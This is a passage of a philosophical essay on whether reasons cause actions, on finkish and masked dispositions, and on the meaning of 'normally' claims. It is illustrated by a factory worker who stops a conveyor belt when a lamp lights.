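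This admission is awkward for von Wright, because if agreement were all that mattered, a brainwasher who got the man to agree with his explanation would make it true. Von Wright can reply that the explanation must also fit the man's wider history, but then its truth depends mostly on that fit and little on the agreement. The wider history is also evidence of whether the man would have kept his promise without the prospect of a favour, which seems to be a fact about him that held before anyone agreed on anything.

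### Davidson's challenge

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) proposes the kind of fact that von Wright rejects. Davidson noted that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. A man might want to lose weight and think that exercise would help, yet exercise only because a friend asked him to come along. Davidson held that if the man exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, then his want and his belief caused him to exercise. Davidson thought there was no better way to draw the distinction, and the demand that opponents find one is known as Davidson's challenge.

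Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, interprets Davidson's claim as more modest than it may sound. We explain why a sugar cube dissolved by saying that it was soluble and that somebody put it in coffee. For Davidson, wanting something is a standing tendency rather like solubility, triggered by an event such as coming to believe something. He holds that some strict law of nature covers the events involved, but the law won't mention wants or beliefs, and nobody has to know it to explain an action. So if the foreman says that the worker stopped the belt because she saw the lamp, he is committed to there being a causal story, though he need not be able to tell it.

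This has been the majority view since the 1960s. One of its attractions is that it explains the observer's predictions about the man and his promises. If the prospect of a favour causes him to keep them, he will probably break one that brings him nothing.

### Buying a bicycle for the wrong reason

A reason can cause an action without being the reason the person acted on. Severin Schroeder (not the Schroeder who wrote about Ronnie and Freddie) gives an example in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions* (2019). A man with a half-hearted intention to go on cycling tours mentions it to an acquaintance, who tells him that the local bicycle shop is in trouble and persuades him to help the owner by buying something. Out of sympathy, he buys a bicycle. His intention to go on tours caused the purchase, because without it the conversation would never have turned to the shop. But he didn't buy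 the bicycle in order to go on tours. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, in which the reason causes the action by a route that prevents it from being the reason for which the person acted.

Davidson's defenders therefore have to say that the reason must cause the action in the right way. John Hyman, whose reply Schroeder discusses, thinks the problem is not peculiar to reasons. Suppose a driver takes a sleeping drug, becomes drowsy, crashes and knocks himself unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, though not in the way sleeping drugs are meant to. Hyman says that a desire is likewise still a cause of the action when it leads to it by a deviant route, and that an explanation citing the desire is still causal. He seems to accept that nobody can spell out what the right way is.

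Schroeder replies that we usually can't trace the routes. Suppose the buyer seriously wants to go on tours, support the shop and look sporty in front of his neighbours. He says honestly that he bought the bicycle for the tours, but for all he knows, he wouldn't have bought it if he hadn't also wanted to impress the neighbours. If his reason is whatever caused the purchase in the right way, he doesn't know his own reason, and the concept becomes useless in daily life.

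That objection seems too quick, because a causalist can accept that people sometimes don't know their reasons. The deviant chain is the more serious problem, because it shows that Davidson's account of the distinction is at best incomplete. The sympathetic buyer meets its conditions for buying the bicycle in order to go on tours.

### Doing without causes

Kietzmann argues that Anscombe's and von Wright's views can together meet Davidson's challenge. Anscombe held that people normally know what they are intentionally doing, and why, without observing themselves, and she called this *practical knowledge*. The worker knows that she is stopping the belt because of the lamp without having to watch her hand go to the switch and infer it. Kietzmann proposes that the reason she acts on is the one that figures in her practical knowledge, while her other reasons are merely reasons she has.

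Davidson doubted that people always have such knowledge. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Michael Thompson replied that practical knowledge is about what one is in the middle of doing. Even if the bottom sheet comes out blank, the man can still truly say that he is making ten copies, as long as he can try again. Kietzmann doesn't claim that this reply settles the matter.

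Self-deception is harder to deal with. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to his friend Betty, who is in financial trouble. He believes he is doing it to help her, but he actually wants to appear generous. His practical knowledge, if it can be called knowledge, contains the wrong reason. Kietzmann therefore adds von Wright's test, which requires that the reason also fit Adrian's character, opinions and other actions. On Davidson's account, one part of Adrian's mind holds the flattering reason while another holds the reason that causes him to act.

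Kietzmann also bases an objection on Davidson's own description of how an interpreter works out someone's reasons. The interpreter looks for the most coherent story about the person and never investigates causes. Davidson calls the reason the interpreter settles on a cause only afterwards, so Kietzmann thinks Davidson could drop the word "cause" without loss.

But how people find something out can differ from what makes it true. A doctor can recognise measles by the rash without looking for the virus that caused it. Kietzmann then appeals to von Wright's point about thirst, that researchers have to identify a reason before they can look for its neural counterpart. This doesn't seem decisive either, since doctors also had to recognise measles before anyone could look for the virus.

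*The Role of Causes in Action Explanations* (Hatziioannou, 1997) argues that Davidson's causal condition adds no explanatory force to an account of someone's reasons, but also that von Wright fails to solve what he called the problem of congruence. When a worker presses a switch, her muscles move because of events in her nervous system, yet her hand tends to go to the switch just when she has a reason to press it. If her reasons cause nothing, something else has to explain the match. Von Wright's remarks about how upbringing "programmes" the nervous system would help explain it, but only by citing causes.

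### Why her own answer carries weight

In practice, everyone in this dispute would begin by asking the worker. Von Wright's reason for doing so is that agents usually know more than anyone else about what reasons they had. The worker knows whether she noticed the lamp and whether she was thinking about lunch. But he doesn't think this makes her a better judge of which of these moved her.

Wittgenstein gave her more authority than that. In *Two Orders of Things*, Queloz (2017) reconstructs his view that what a person sincerely gives as her reason is what we *call* her reason. In the terms used above for understanding, her statement is a criterion of her reason, not a symptom of some process inside her. Wittgenstein imagined someone who always guessed correctly what Wittgenstein was saying to himself. The guesses would still have to be checked against Wittgenstein's own truthful confession,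 and so would the results of a brain scan.

Schroeder, who shares this view, explains why people would want such a concept. When we ask for someone's reasons, we ask her to justify what she did, and she answers with what she thinks counts in its favour. It may not matter whether she had that thought before she acted.

This is convincing about what the worker is prepared to stand by, but less so about what she will do tomorrow, because someone could sincerely cite the lamp yet stop the belt only when she has company. Queloz allows that insincerity and self-deception can defeat a person's statement about her reasons. One odd episode isn't enough for an observer to show that they have, but he has a fair case if her explanation conflicts with what she does in many similar situations and his own predicts her behaviour better. Even then he should put his explanation to her first, because she may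 know something he doesn't.

### Experiments on mistaken self-explanation

Psychologists have given observers further grounds for caution. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments that changed people's behavior and compared the changes with what they said about themselves. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to repeat it. They told some that the research was very important, and gave others little reason beyond idle curiosity. The people given little reason learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain than the others.

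Valins and Ray played a rhythmic sound to people with a phobia of snakes and told them it was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they saw a slide with the word "shock", which announced a real shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and taken them for noise. Yet their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no sign of a change.

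In a third experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions then shifted towards what they had written. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. A control group remembered its old opinions without difficulty.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and behaviour. When people explain themselves, they often rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause such behaviour. Their explanations may still be right, especially when the real influence was easy to notice and seemed a plausible cause.

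Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete, and argued that its data did not hold up once one allowed for cues about what the experimenter expected. Nisbett and Wilson had treated the similarity between subjects' and outside observers' explanations as evidence against inner access. Adair and Spinner objected that subjects with perfect access would also agree with observers who had guessed correctly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) discusses Nisbett and Wilson's best-known case, a choice between stockings. It argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that a person may be able to introspect the process without knowing the causes.

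Something can likewise influence an action without being a reason for it. The fake heartbeat influenced people who approached the snake, but it wasn't a consideration in favour of approaching it. Someone could know nothing of its effect and still be right that she went up to the snake because the experimenter asked her to. The experiments therefore don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. They do suggest that the worker might sincerely say she stopped the belt "because the lamp was lit" even when something else had moved her, since that is the most plausible explanation.

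### Stopping the belt to please a supervisor

The foreman stood by all 100 times the lamp lit, so his record includes no case where the worker had nobody to impress. Suppose he leaves, and a counter on the belt records the next 40 times the lamp lights. A supervisor stands beside her for 20 of them, and she stops the belt every time. For the other 20 she is alone, with a clear view and a working switch, and she stops it 12 times. She says, apparently sincerely, that she always stops it because of the lamp.

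Wanting to please the supervisor would not show that she fails to understand the lamp. She could hardly please him by stopping at the right moments without knowing which moments those are, unless she was reading his face. That is unlikely, because she also stopped 12 times when she was alone.

If Davidson is right, whether she acted on the lamp, on her wish to please, or on both depends on what caused each stop and how. The foreman can estimate from her rate when alone that she would have stopped about 12 of the 20 times without the supervisor, so about 8 stops seem to have depended on his presence. The foreman can't tell which 8, or assume that she acted on the lamp the other 12 times. She may have stopped to please the supervisor then too, even though she would have stopped without him.

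On Wittgenstein's view, her answer entitles the foreman to say that she stopped because of the lamp, unless he has good evidence that she is deceiving him or deceiving herself. The counter gives him some evidence, but it isn't conclusive. She may pay less attention when she is alone but still be acting on the lamp whenever she stops.

Von Wright would have the foreman show her the figures. She might then admit that she mostly stops for the supervisor's sake, or she might tell him something he didn't know, such as that the supervisor minds a second machine that otherwise distracts her. If they agree on an explanation that fits the rest of her record and predicts her later behaviour, there is nothing more for the foreman to find out about her reason. Her motives for some stops may have been confused. Von Wright can say that no fact about her real reason is missing in those cases, whereas Davidson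 has to suppose that a causal explanation exists even if nobody ever finds it. On either view, the relevant figure for deciding whether the foreman can leave her alone at the belt is 12 out of 20.

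## Dispositions that do not show

When the worker was alone, she let the belt run 8 of the 20 times the lamp lit. The foreman may still say that she is disposed to stop it and just didn't on those 8 occasions. But it is not obvious what would make his claim true, since the lamp lit each time and she did not respond.

The simplest account of dispositions is the *simple conditional analysis*, on which a thing is disposed to respond R to a stimulus S if and only if it would do R were S to occur. A glass is fragile if it would break if someone struck it, and a man is irascible if he would get angry if someone provoked him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. The analysis explains how a glass can be fragile while it sits in a cupboard, since its fragility depends on what would happen if someone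 struck it.

The simple analysis also has the awkward consequence that nobody could ever fail to do what they were disposed to do. On each of the 8 occasions, the lamp lit and the worker did not stop the belt, so it was false that she would stop it if the lamp lit. By the simple analysis, she was therefore not disposed to stop it on any of those occasions. An observer who thought he had seen someone fail to act on a disposition would have attributed the wrong disposition.

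### Finks and masks

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample involving a device he called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it. When the device is attached to a live wire, it makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it, before any current flows. The wire is live until it is touched, but it would not conduct if touched. The device can also make a dead wire live just as something touches it. So a conditional such as "if a conductor touched it, it would conduct current" can be false of a thing that has the disposition and true of a thing that lacks it.

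David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish as soon as anything tested it. A live wire is finkishly disposed to electrocute people if it has a circuit-breaker fast enough to cut the power before anyone who touches it is electrocuted. Lewis uses this example to answer a doubt about timing. If a wire stays live for a moment after the touch, some current ought to flow, and if it goes dead at that very instant, the case sounds like magic. Lewis points out that many dispositions take time to act. Electrocuting someone takes a certain power for a certain time, so the wire can go dead after the touch but before it electrocutes anyone.

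People can have finkish dispositions too. Lewis mentions vexation as one of the things that build up before a response, and he notes that peace and quiet can soothe an irascible man. Suppose an irascible man's sister starts to play the piano at the first sign of an insult. The music calms him so much that he stops being irascible for the evening, before his vexation turns into anger. He was irascible when the insult came, even though it would not have made him angry.

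A *mask*, or antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. The philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird brought such cases into the debate in 1992 and 1998. One example is the glass in its packing material. Another is a poison swallowed together with its antidote. The person survives, but the poison keeps the chemical properties that make it lethal. Yli-Vakkuri's *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions* (2010) gives a psychological case. Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home from work, but every evening her roommates confiscate her cigarettes. She never smokes, but her disposition to smoke is as strong as ever.

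For an observer, the two differ in what is true when the disposition does not show. While the piano plays, the man is not irascible, and a second insult would not anger him either. Mary, standing in her hallway without cigarettes, would still light one if a neighbour offered it.

### Repairing the analysis

Lewis tried to save the conditional by adding a clause. On his reformed analysis, a thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus S if it has some intrinsic property (one that doesn't depend on its surroundings) that would, together with S, cause R if the thing kept the property for long enough. This works for the wire, which would conduct if it kept the free electrons that make it live, but not for the poison, which keeps its chemistry throughout and still doesn't kill.

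Lewis suggested handling masks by describing the disposition more exactly. Perhaps the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. The philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by treating every counterexample this way. Mary would then be disposed to smoke when she gets home and has cigarettes. She has none, so her behaviour matches her disposition.

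That choice of words makes a thing's dispositions depend on its surroundings. Lewis has a good argument against this. A sorcerer takes a liking to one fragile glass and resolves that, if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell to make it tough. He has not touched the glass, which is exactly like the others from its production line, so if they are fragile, it must be fragile too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument also counts against Lewis's own treatment of the packed glass, which is just like its unpacked neighbours.

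The more exact description is still useful to the foreman. When crates hid the lamp, it lit but the worker did not see it. If her disposition is to stop the belt when the lamp lights, the crates kept her from acting on it. If her disposition is to stop the belt when she *sees* the lamp light, the condition for it was not met that day. The foreman can choose either description, but he should use the same one each time he counts failures.

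One could also add "other things being equal" to the conditional, but critics reply that the conditional then means only "she would stop it unless she didn't".

### Habits and proportions

Michael Fara's *Dispositions and Habituals* (2005) starts from sentences about habits, which linguists call *habituals*. "Peter sings when he's in the shower" is true even if Peter had a sore throat on Tuesday and showered in silence. As Yli-Vakkuri states Fara's proposal, something is disposed to respond R to S if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it does R when S occurs, where "does R when S occurs" is a habitual. A habitual is true if every exception to it is permissible.

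A claim about what something does can be false even if it has no actual exceptions. If nobody ever switches on a certain toaster oven, "This toaster oven crushes oranges when it's switched on" has no exceptions, but it is plainly false. Fara therefore considers possible situations in which somebody does switch it on, and looks at what would happen in the ones most like the actual situation.

This fits how the foreman speaks. He says that the worker stops the belt when the lamp lights, and he doesn't take it back over one or two failures. Yli-Vakkuri objects that the account explains less than it seems to, because saying that something holds with permissible exceptions, without saying which exceptions are permissible, only says that it holds other things being equal. And if Fara drops his account of exceptions and reads habituals in their ordinary sense, Mary is a counterexample again. She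 is disposed to smoke when she gets home, but "Mary smokes when she gets home" is false if her roommates always get to her cigarettes first. The objection seems right as a criticism of a definition, but people may still be fairly good at recognising permissible exceptions that they can't define.

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) proposed that something is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. Each case is a possible scenario that specifies everything causally relevant to the response. A fragile glass would survive a blow if it was wrapped up, but it would break in plenty of other cases, so it counts as fragile. One can imagine a machine that breaks a steel bar whenever someone taps it, but the bar would break in too few cases to count as fragile.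 The suitable proportion depends partly on the speaker's context.

Their proposal also explains comparisons. One glass can be more fragile than another, and one worker more disposed than another to stop the belt, whereas a single conditional is either true or false. They raise another problem for single conditionals, that of "Achilles' heels". A concrete block with one weak corner isn't fragile, even if it is about to land on that corner and break.

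The proportion they have in mind is taken over all possible cases, while the foreman's success rate covers only the sample that the factory's routines produce. The second worker, at the belt with terrible wiring, stopped it only 40 times out of 100. But the switch works in many of the possible cases, and in those she would stop the belt, so she may be as strongly disposed to do so as anyone in the factory. The first worker stopped her belt 20 times out of 20 with a supervisor beside her, which would be a poor guide to what she would do with nobody watching.

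However, it is hard to say what the proportion is a proportion *of*. There are infinitely many possible cases, and nobody has a standard that ordinary speakers could be using to compare the sizes of such collections. Some cases presumably count for more than others because they are closer to how things actually are. Barbara Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that the cases have to be maximally specific, which Manley and Wasserman had not implied. If so, "she would stop it in most cases" can't be a summary of a few typical situations such as "she is alone" and "she is tired", because each of those covers endless complete scenarios, and she stops the belt in only some of them.

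In *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, Rooij and Schulz (2021) develop the approach based on habituals along lines that Quine suggested. On their account, a drop of liquid is flammable because it belongs to a kind of liquid that burns, which explains how people can be confident about a drop that nobody has lit. The account helps less with the worker. The foreman may expect a new employee to stop the belt because trained workers do, but once he has a record of 40 times the light came on, he wants to know whether she is like the others.

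### Interference from inside

Mary's roommates and the dead switch are external obstacles, but many of the things that keep people from responding are internal, such as fear, distraction, or wanting something else more. Choi denies that internal obstacles can be finks or masks. He says that an object lacks a disposition if something in its own make-up would prevent the response. If he is right, a worker who misses the lamp because she is daydreaming lacks the disposition to respond to it.

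Randolph Clarke thinks that what interferes with an agent's disposition can be part of the agent. Simon Kittle (2015) retells two of Clarke's cases in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. In the first, a strong man acquires a condition that saps his strength only when he touches something heavy. His strength is finkish, because he loses it just when he would use it, and the fink is part of him. The second case comes from Clarke's childhood. Playing American football at eight or nine, he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal line and dropped the ball. He was able to carry the ball to the line, but his disposition to drop things while running masked that ability.

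Choi replies that this reasoning would allow absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, but a layer of oxide forms on it and protects it. If internal masks are possible, we could say that aluminium is disposed to rust and that its own oxide masks the disposition. We could also say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky because of its weight, and that its ability to fly masks this disposition. Choi thinks Clarke needs a principled way to distinguish these cases from the strong man and the dropped ball, and doubts that there is one.

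Kittle argues that a stimulus and a response are not enough to pick out a disposition. In his example, Ally, a metallurgist, sorts metal rods in her laboratory by whether they break when dropped at between 10 and 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero. At home she sorts her kitchenware by whether it breaks when dropped. A rod that counts as breakable in the laboratory would not count as breakable in the kitchen, but Ally isn't contradicting herself, because each disposition includes the circumstances in which the response is to occur.

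Kittle also points out that dispositions differ in strength. An irascible man may lose his temper only about half the time someone provokes him. Kittle suggests that it is absurd to attribute two opposed dispositions to the same thing when both are strong and hold in the same circumstances. If a bird must fly in at least 90 per cent of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can't also be disposed to fall unless falling in 10 per cent or fewer is enough. Weak dispositions can coexist. A boy might count as disposed to score if he would succeed in 30 per cent of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he would drop it in 20 per cent. (The percentages are only illustrations.) When he drops the ball on his way to the line, his disposition to drop it has masked his disposition to score.

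On this view, the worker can be disposed both to stop the belt and to drift off when she is alone, but the two dispositions can't both be very strong. A drawback is that much depends on how strong a disposition must be to count as one. Kittle says that this threshold varies with our purpose in classifying things, and that we set a low one for scoring because even the best players score only some of the time. A foreman responsible for keeping people's hands safe would presumably set a high one, and might deny that someone who stops the belt 12 times out of 20 is disposed to stop it.

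Something may interfere with a person's dispositions even if it is inside their body. In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones. *Finking Frankfurt*, by Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, opens with a case in which Laertes is about to stab Hamlet, and Claudius has secretly put a device in Laertes' brain to make sure that he does. It is natural to regard the device as interfering with Laertes, even though it is inside him. Cohen and Handfield contrast such devices with the addiction of a man who takes a drug willingly. They think it is much harder to say that he has an intact disposition to refuse the drug and that his addiction merely interferes with it, because the addiction is part of him in a way the device is not part of Laertes.

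How long the interfering factor lasts probably matters more than where it is. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject one reply to Saul Kripke's puzzle about rules. According to this reply, a person who makes mistakes in following a rule is disposed to follow it correctly, but her other dispositions mask this one. Handfield and Bird object that at least some of those other dispositions are intrinsic to her and relatively permanent. If fright at a wasp keeps the worker from noticing the lamp, it is easy to think of the fright as interfering with something that returns when the wasp has gone. But if she has daydreamed through every afternoon for twenty years, it is at least as natural to say that she isn't strongly disposed to stop the belt in the afternoon.

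Rival desires are the most common interference, and they can last a long time and be the person's own. People often feel that their desires conflict and that one sometimes overrides another. In *Conflicts of Desire*, Ashwell argues that this experience is a good guide to how people are disposed to behave. Someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat the cake has conflicting dispositions as well as conflicting desires. If Choi were right that nothing inside a person can mask her dispositions, she would have had no disposition to refuse the cake when she ate it, and it would be hard to see what she had been struggling with.

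### Is wanting or believing a disposition?

Many philosophers think that having a goal or a belief is just having certain dispositions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, on his view, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

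The definitions of belief and desire each mention the other state, so no belief goes with any one action. A saboteur and a conscientious worker can both believe that a lit lamp means the belt must stop, but the saboteur is disposed to let the belt run. When a person fails to respond, an observer can therefore revise his view of what she believes or of what she wants, and he cannot tell from one failure which to change.

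The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a broader account of belief. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, believing something involves dispositions to behave in certain ways, to enter other mental states (for example, by drawing conclusions), and to have certain conscious experiences. Someone who believes that the lamp means "stop" will tend to stop the belt, to infer that something is wrong when the lamp lights, and to feel surprised if everyone ignores it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini criticize him for giving no argument for including experiences, even though a theory with only the first two kinds of disposition can answer many of the same objections.

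Schwitzgebel also allows for excusing conditions. A person may fail to show part of the pattern and still fully believe, if something suitable explains the failure. If a colleague is holding the worker's arm, her failure to press the switch hardly counts against her belief. Excusing conditions explain why a belief does not show, much as masks explain why a fragile object does not break. As with masks, the question remains what may count as an excusing condition.

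Schwitzgebel's account adds a way to describe people who show only part of the pattern and have no excuse for lacking the rest. He treats someone with some but not all of the dispositions typical of a belief as a borderline case of a believer. Suppose the factory changes the lamp from red to blue. Asked what blue means, the worker says "stop" at once, and she is annoyed when a colleague ignores it. But when her own lamp turns blue, she often carries on for a minute. It would be misleading to call her unsure, because she would bet her wages that blue means "stop". Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between believing it and not, and that once the foreman has listed what she does, says and feels, he has no further fact to find out. That is a sensible account of what she believes, but it doesn't settle whether the foreman should leave her at the belt.

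Schwitzgebel himself has written that most contemporary philosophers of mind are probably representationalists, who hold that a belief is a representation inside the person rather than a set of dispositions. For them, the dispositions are effects of the belief and evidence for it. A person could have the belief and show very little of the pattern if whatever normally connects the representation to her behaviour was not working.

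In *Belief & Desire*, Björn Petersson (2000) discusses Michael Smith's suggestion that a desire tends to endure when the person sees that its object is missing, and disposes her to bring the object about. Following David Hume, Petersson replies that some desires fade when their object is absent. A man might want to see an old friend whenever she is in town and hardly think of her when she isn't. Petersson still keeps a dispositional view, on which desires are also real inner states that drive what people do. On a rival view, the *hedonic theory*, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If that were right, a person who never tried to get what she wanted could want it as much as anyone.

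The obvious objection to tying desire to action is that people want many things they do nothing about. Ashwell (2014) suggests that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions behind such objections. If a disposition can be masked, meaning that something keeps it from showing, then someone who never acts on a desire may still be disposed to act on it. This also makes it easier to attribute desires that nobody has. An observer who says that a man deeply wants to write a novel, but that a rival desire has masked this every day for thirty years, should have some other evidence that he wants to write one.

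### Four readings of one failure

Suppose the foreman says "She did not do what she is disposed to do" about one of the 8 times the worker let the belt run. This sentence can now mean several things.

He may mean that something blocked her disposition. Suppose a second machine was making a racket and she was busy with it. She was still disposed to stop the belt while it was running, and would have stopped it if the noise had ended. In that case, he can expect her to stop it next time if he moves the other machine, and he doesn't need to retrain her.

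The foreman may mean instead that she had lost the disposition, perhaps only briefly. Suppose she panicked so badly when the lamp lit that for half a minute she could not have said what it was for. Quieting the other machine would then have made no difference. Her disposition would have been finkish, because the signal itself removed it. The simple conditional analysis implies that she lacked the disposition even before the lamp lit, since it was already false that she would stop the belt if it did. On Lewis's analysis, the foreman can truly say that she had the disposition until the lamp lit, but not that she had it throughout.

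Or perhaps she only had a tendency. If being disposed to stop the belt when alone just means stopping it in about 60 per cent of cases, we would expect 8 failures in 20, and no blocker is needed to explain them. Each failure may have a detailed cause, but we can attribute the disposition without finding it. In this case the foreman should expect the failures to continue at about the same rate, and removing the second machine will change little unless its noise helped weaken the tendency.

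Finally, the foreman may have attributed the wrong disposition. Her 20 stops beside the supervisor and her 12 alone still need an explanation, which may be that she is disposed to stop the belt whenever somebody is likely to find out if she doesn't. If all 12 came in the half-hours before the supervisor's rounds, and all 8 failures came just after he had left, the foreman would do better to attribute that disposition than to keep looking for whatever blocked the first one.

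## What "normally" claims

Whichever disposition the foreman attributes to the worker, he will probably say only that she *normally* stops the belt when the lamp lights. Two people who agree on every entry in his record may still disagree about whether that sentence is true, because they mean different things by "normally".

### Frequency, requirement and explanation

On a *frequency reading*, the foreman means that she stops the belt most of the times the lamp lights. On a *requirement reading*, he means that her training or the function of her job calls for it. On an *explanation reading*, he means that one should expect her to stop it, given the right kind of explanation of her behavior. Each can be true while the others are false, but people seldom notice the difference because all three are usually true together.

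Anna works at a belt with a lamp meant for the electricians, and the factory has told her to ignore the lamp. A timer happens to light it just before noon, when she stops the belt for lunch. So she stops the belt nearly every time the lamp lights, but nobody trained her to, and nothing about her suggests she would stop it if the lamp lit at three o'clock. The claim that she normally stops the belt when the lamp lights is therefore true only if "normally" refers to frequency.

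Boris slept through his training and lets the belt run 90 times out of 100. A manager showing visitors around might still say, "Normally he stops it when that comes on," meaning that the factory employs him to do this.

Suppose that nobody trained Carla, the second worker, whose belt has the terrible wiring. The rules tell her to leave jams to the engineers, but she has worked out for herself that the lamp means a jam. Most of the time she doesn't stop the belt, and her job doesn't call for it, but what she understands and cares about explains her 40 stops and leads us to expect another whenever the switch has power.

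Philosophers have defended all of these readings for claims such as "birds normally fly". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Schurz links normality to frequency. He argues that living things must be in their normal states most of the time because otherwise they would not have survived, so "birds normally fly" implies that most birds can fly. He extends this argument to the products of cultural evolution. However, *The Explanatory Link Account of Normality* (2019) points out that "computers turn on when someone presses the button" is true even though most of the world's computers are probably broken or in a junkyard. Ruth Millikan's account is closer to the requirement reading. She ties what is normal for a thing to the history of the family of things it was copied from.

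Bernhard Nickel proposes, in *Between Logic and the World* (2016), that the normal features of a kind are those that the right sorts of explanation can account for. *The Explanatory Link Account of Normality* objects that it is hard to say which sorts are right without already relying on what is normal. It proposes instead that a feature is normal for a kind when the kind of thing involved explains it, and "kind" here can include a single individual over time. Stopping the belt would then be normal for the worker if she does it because of the sort of person she is, whereas Anna stops hers because of the clock.

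A difficulty remains, because the worker's daydreaming may also come from the sort of person she is. The paper allows several contrary outcomes to be normal at once. Cats are normally black, and normally tabby, and nothing has gone wrong with a cat of either colour. But then one can't infer which outcome to expect. If stopping and drifting off are both normal for the worker, the foreman can't use "she normally stops" to predict what she will do at the next lighting.

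An observer who attributes understanding to an agent mostly needs the explanation reading of "normally", since Carla understands her lamp and Anna may not even have noticed hers. Unfortunately, the foreman can only count the frequency.

### "She stops unless she doesn't"

The charge that an open-ended claim is empty is one half of a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange formulated in 1993, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. If the foreman means that the worker stops the belt every time, one failure proves him wrong. If he means that she stops it unless something interferes, and he counts anything that was going on when she failed as interference, then he has said only that she stops it unless she doesn't, which is also true of Boris. Lange compares this to someone who claims she can run a four-minute mile and adds a qualification after each failure, such as "except on this track".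 It soon becomes clear that she hasn't committed herself to anything.

The foreman can spell out part of the clause by saying that she stops the belt when the lamp lights, provided that she can see it, the switch has power and nobody needs the belt. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, call a clause "lazy" if the speaker could replace it with an explicit condition, and they see no problem with lazy clauses. But the foreman can't replace the whole clause, because his list of exceptions is open-ended.

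Lange thinks that a shared understanding of what the clause covers is enough. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* he adds that people must be able to call something a disturbing factor without first finding out whether the expected result occurred. Scientists also leave out factors too rare to matter for their purposes, so an economist who says that prices fall when supply rises needn't mention comets.

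Earman and Roberts reply that agreement within a group doesn't guarantee an honest test, because the whole group might quietly change what counts as interference to suit the data. Critics have accused psychoanalysts of doing this. The foreman can guard against it by covering the column that shows whether the belt stopped and asking a colleague to go through the remaining notes on all 100 lightings, marking those on which something was in the way. If the colleague marks the same four lightings the foreman would have excused, and none on which the belt stopped, the foreman's clause has some content, even though he could never finish writing it down.

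### Excuses that explain something else

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey gave the best-known general reply to the charge in 1995. They compare the clause to a cheque, because whoever uses it promises that every exception has an explanation that wasn't invented just to save the claim. On their account, "other things being equal, As are Bs" has content if it meets three conditions. A and B must be the sort of properties that laws can mention, and the claim must help to explain at least one case. Whenever an A is not B, something must explain both that failure and some other fact that neither follows logically from the failure nor results from it.

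Four of the worker's six failures pass easily. The crates that hid the lamp on two occasions also explain why the forklift had to take a longer route. The power loss explains why the electrician's meter read zero, and the colleague's need for the belt explains why he had pallets waiting at his end.

That leaves the two unexplained failures. The foreman might say that the worker's attention lapsed, but if the running belt is his only evidence for the lapse, this is the kind of excuse that Pietroski and Rey want to exclude. If she also stuck three labels on upside down in the same minute, the lapse explains the labels too and passes the test. The condition requires only that an explanation exists, not that anyone has found it, so the foreman can't yet say whether his "normally" claim meets it.

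Carla's 60 failures all meet the condition, because the bad wiring explains every one of them and also explains why the lights flicker. A worker with even one failure that really had no cause would not meet it. The condition therefore fits the explanation reading much better than the frequency reading.

Earman and Roberts show that this test is too permissive. Take the claim that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and that structure also explains some of its thermal properties. The claim passes the test, but being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. By the same test, the worker normally stops the belt when the radio plays a waltz. Whenever the belt keeps running during a waltz, the dark lamp explains why, and it also explains why nobody is looking for a jam.

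The test requires an explanation for each failure, but it doesn't require A to have anything to do with B. Earman and Roberts see no way to add this requirement without relying on a notion of relevance that we understand only because we already know what a law is. Schurz makes the related criticism that, on this account, "As are normally Bs" means hardly more than that everything about an A that bears on whether it is B has a definite cause. That claim is too weak to connect A with B, and it is also too strong wherever chance plays a part.

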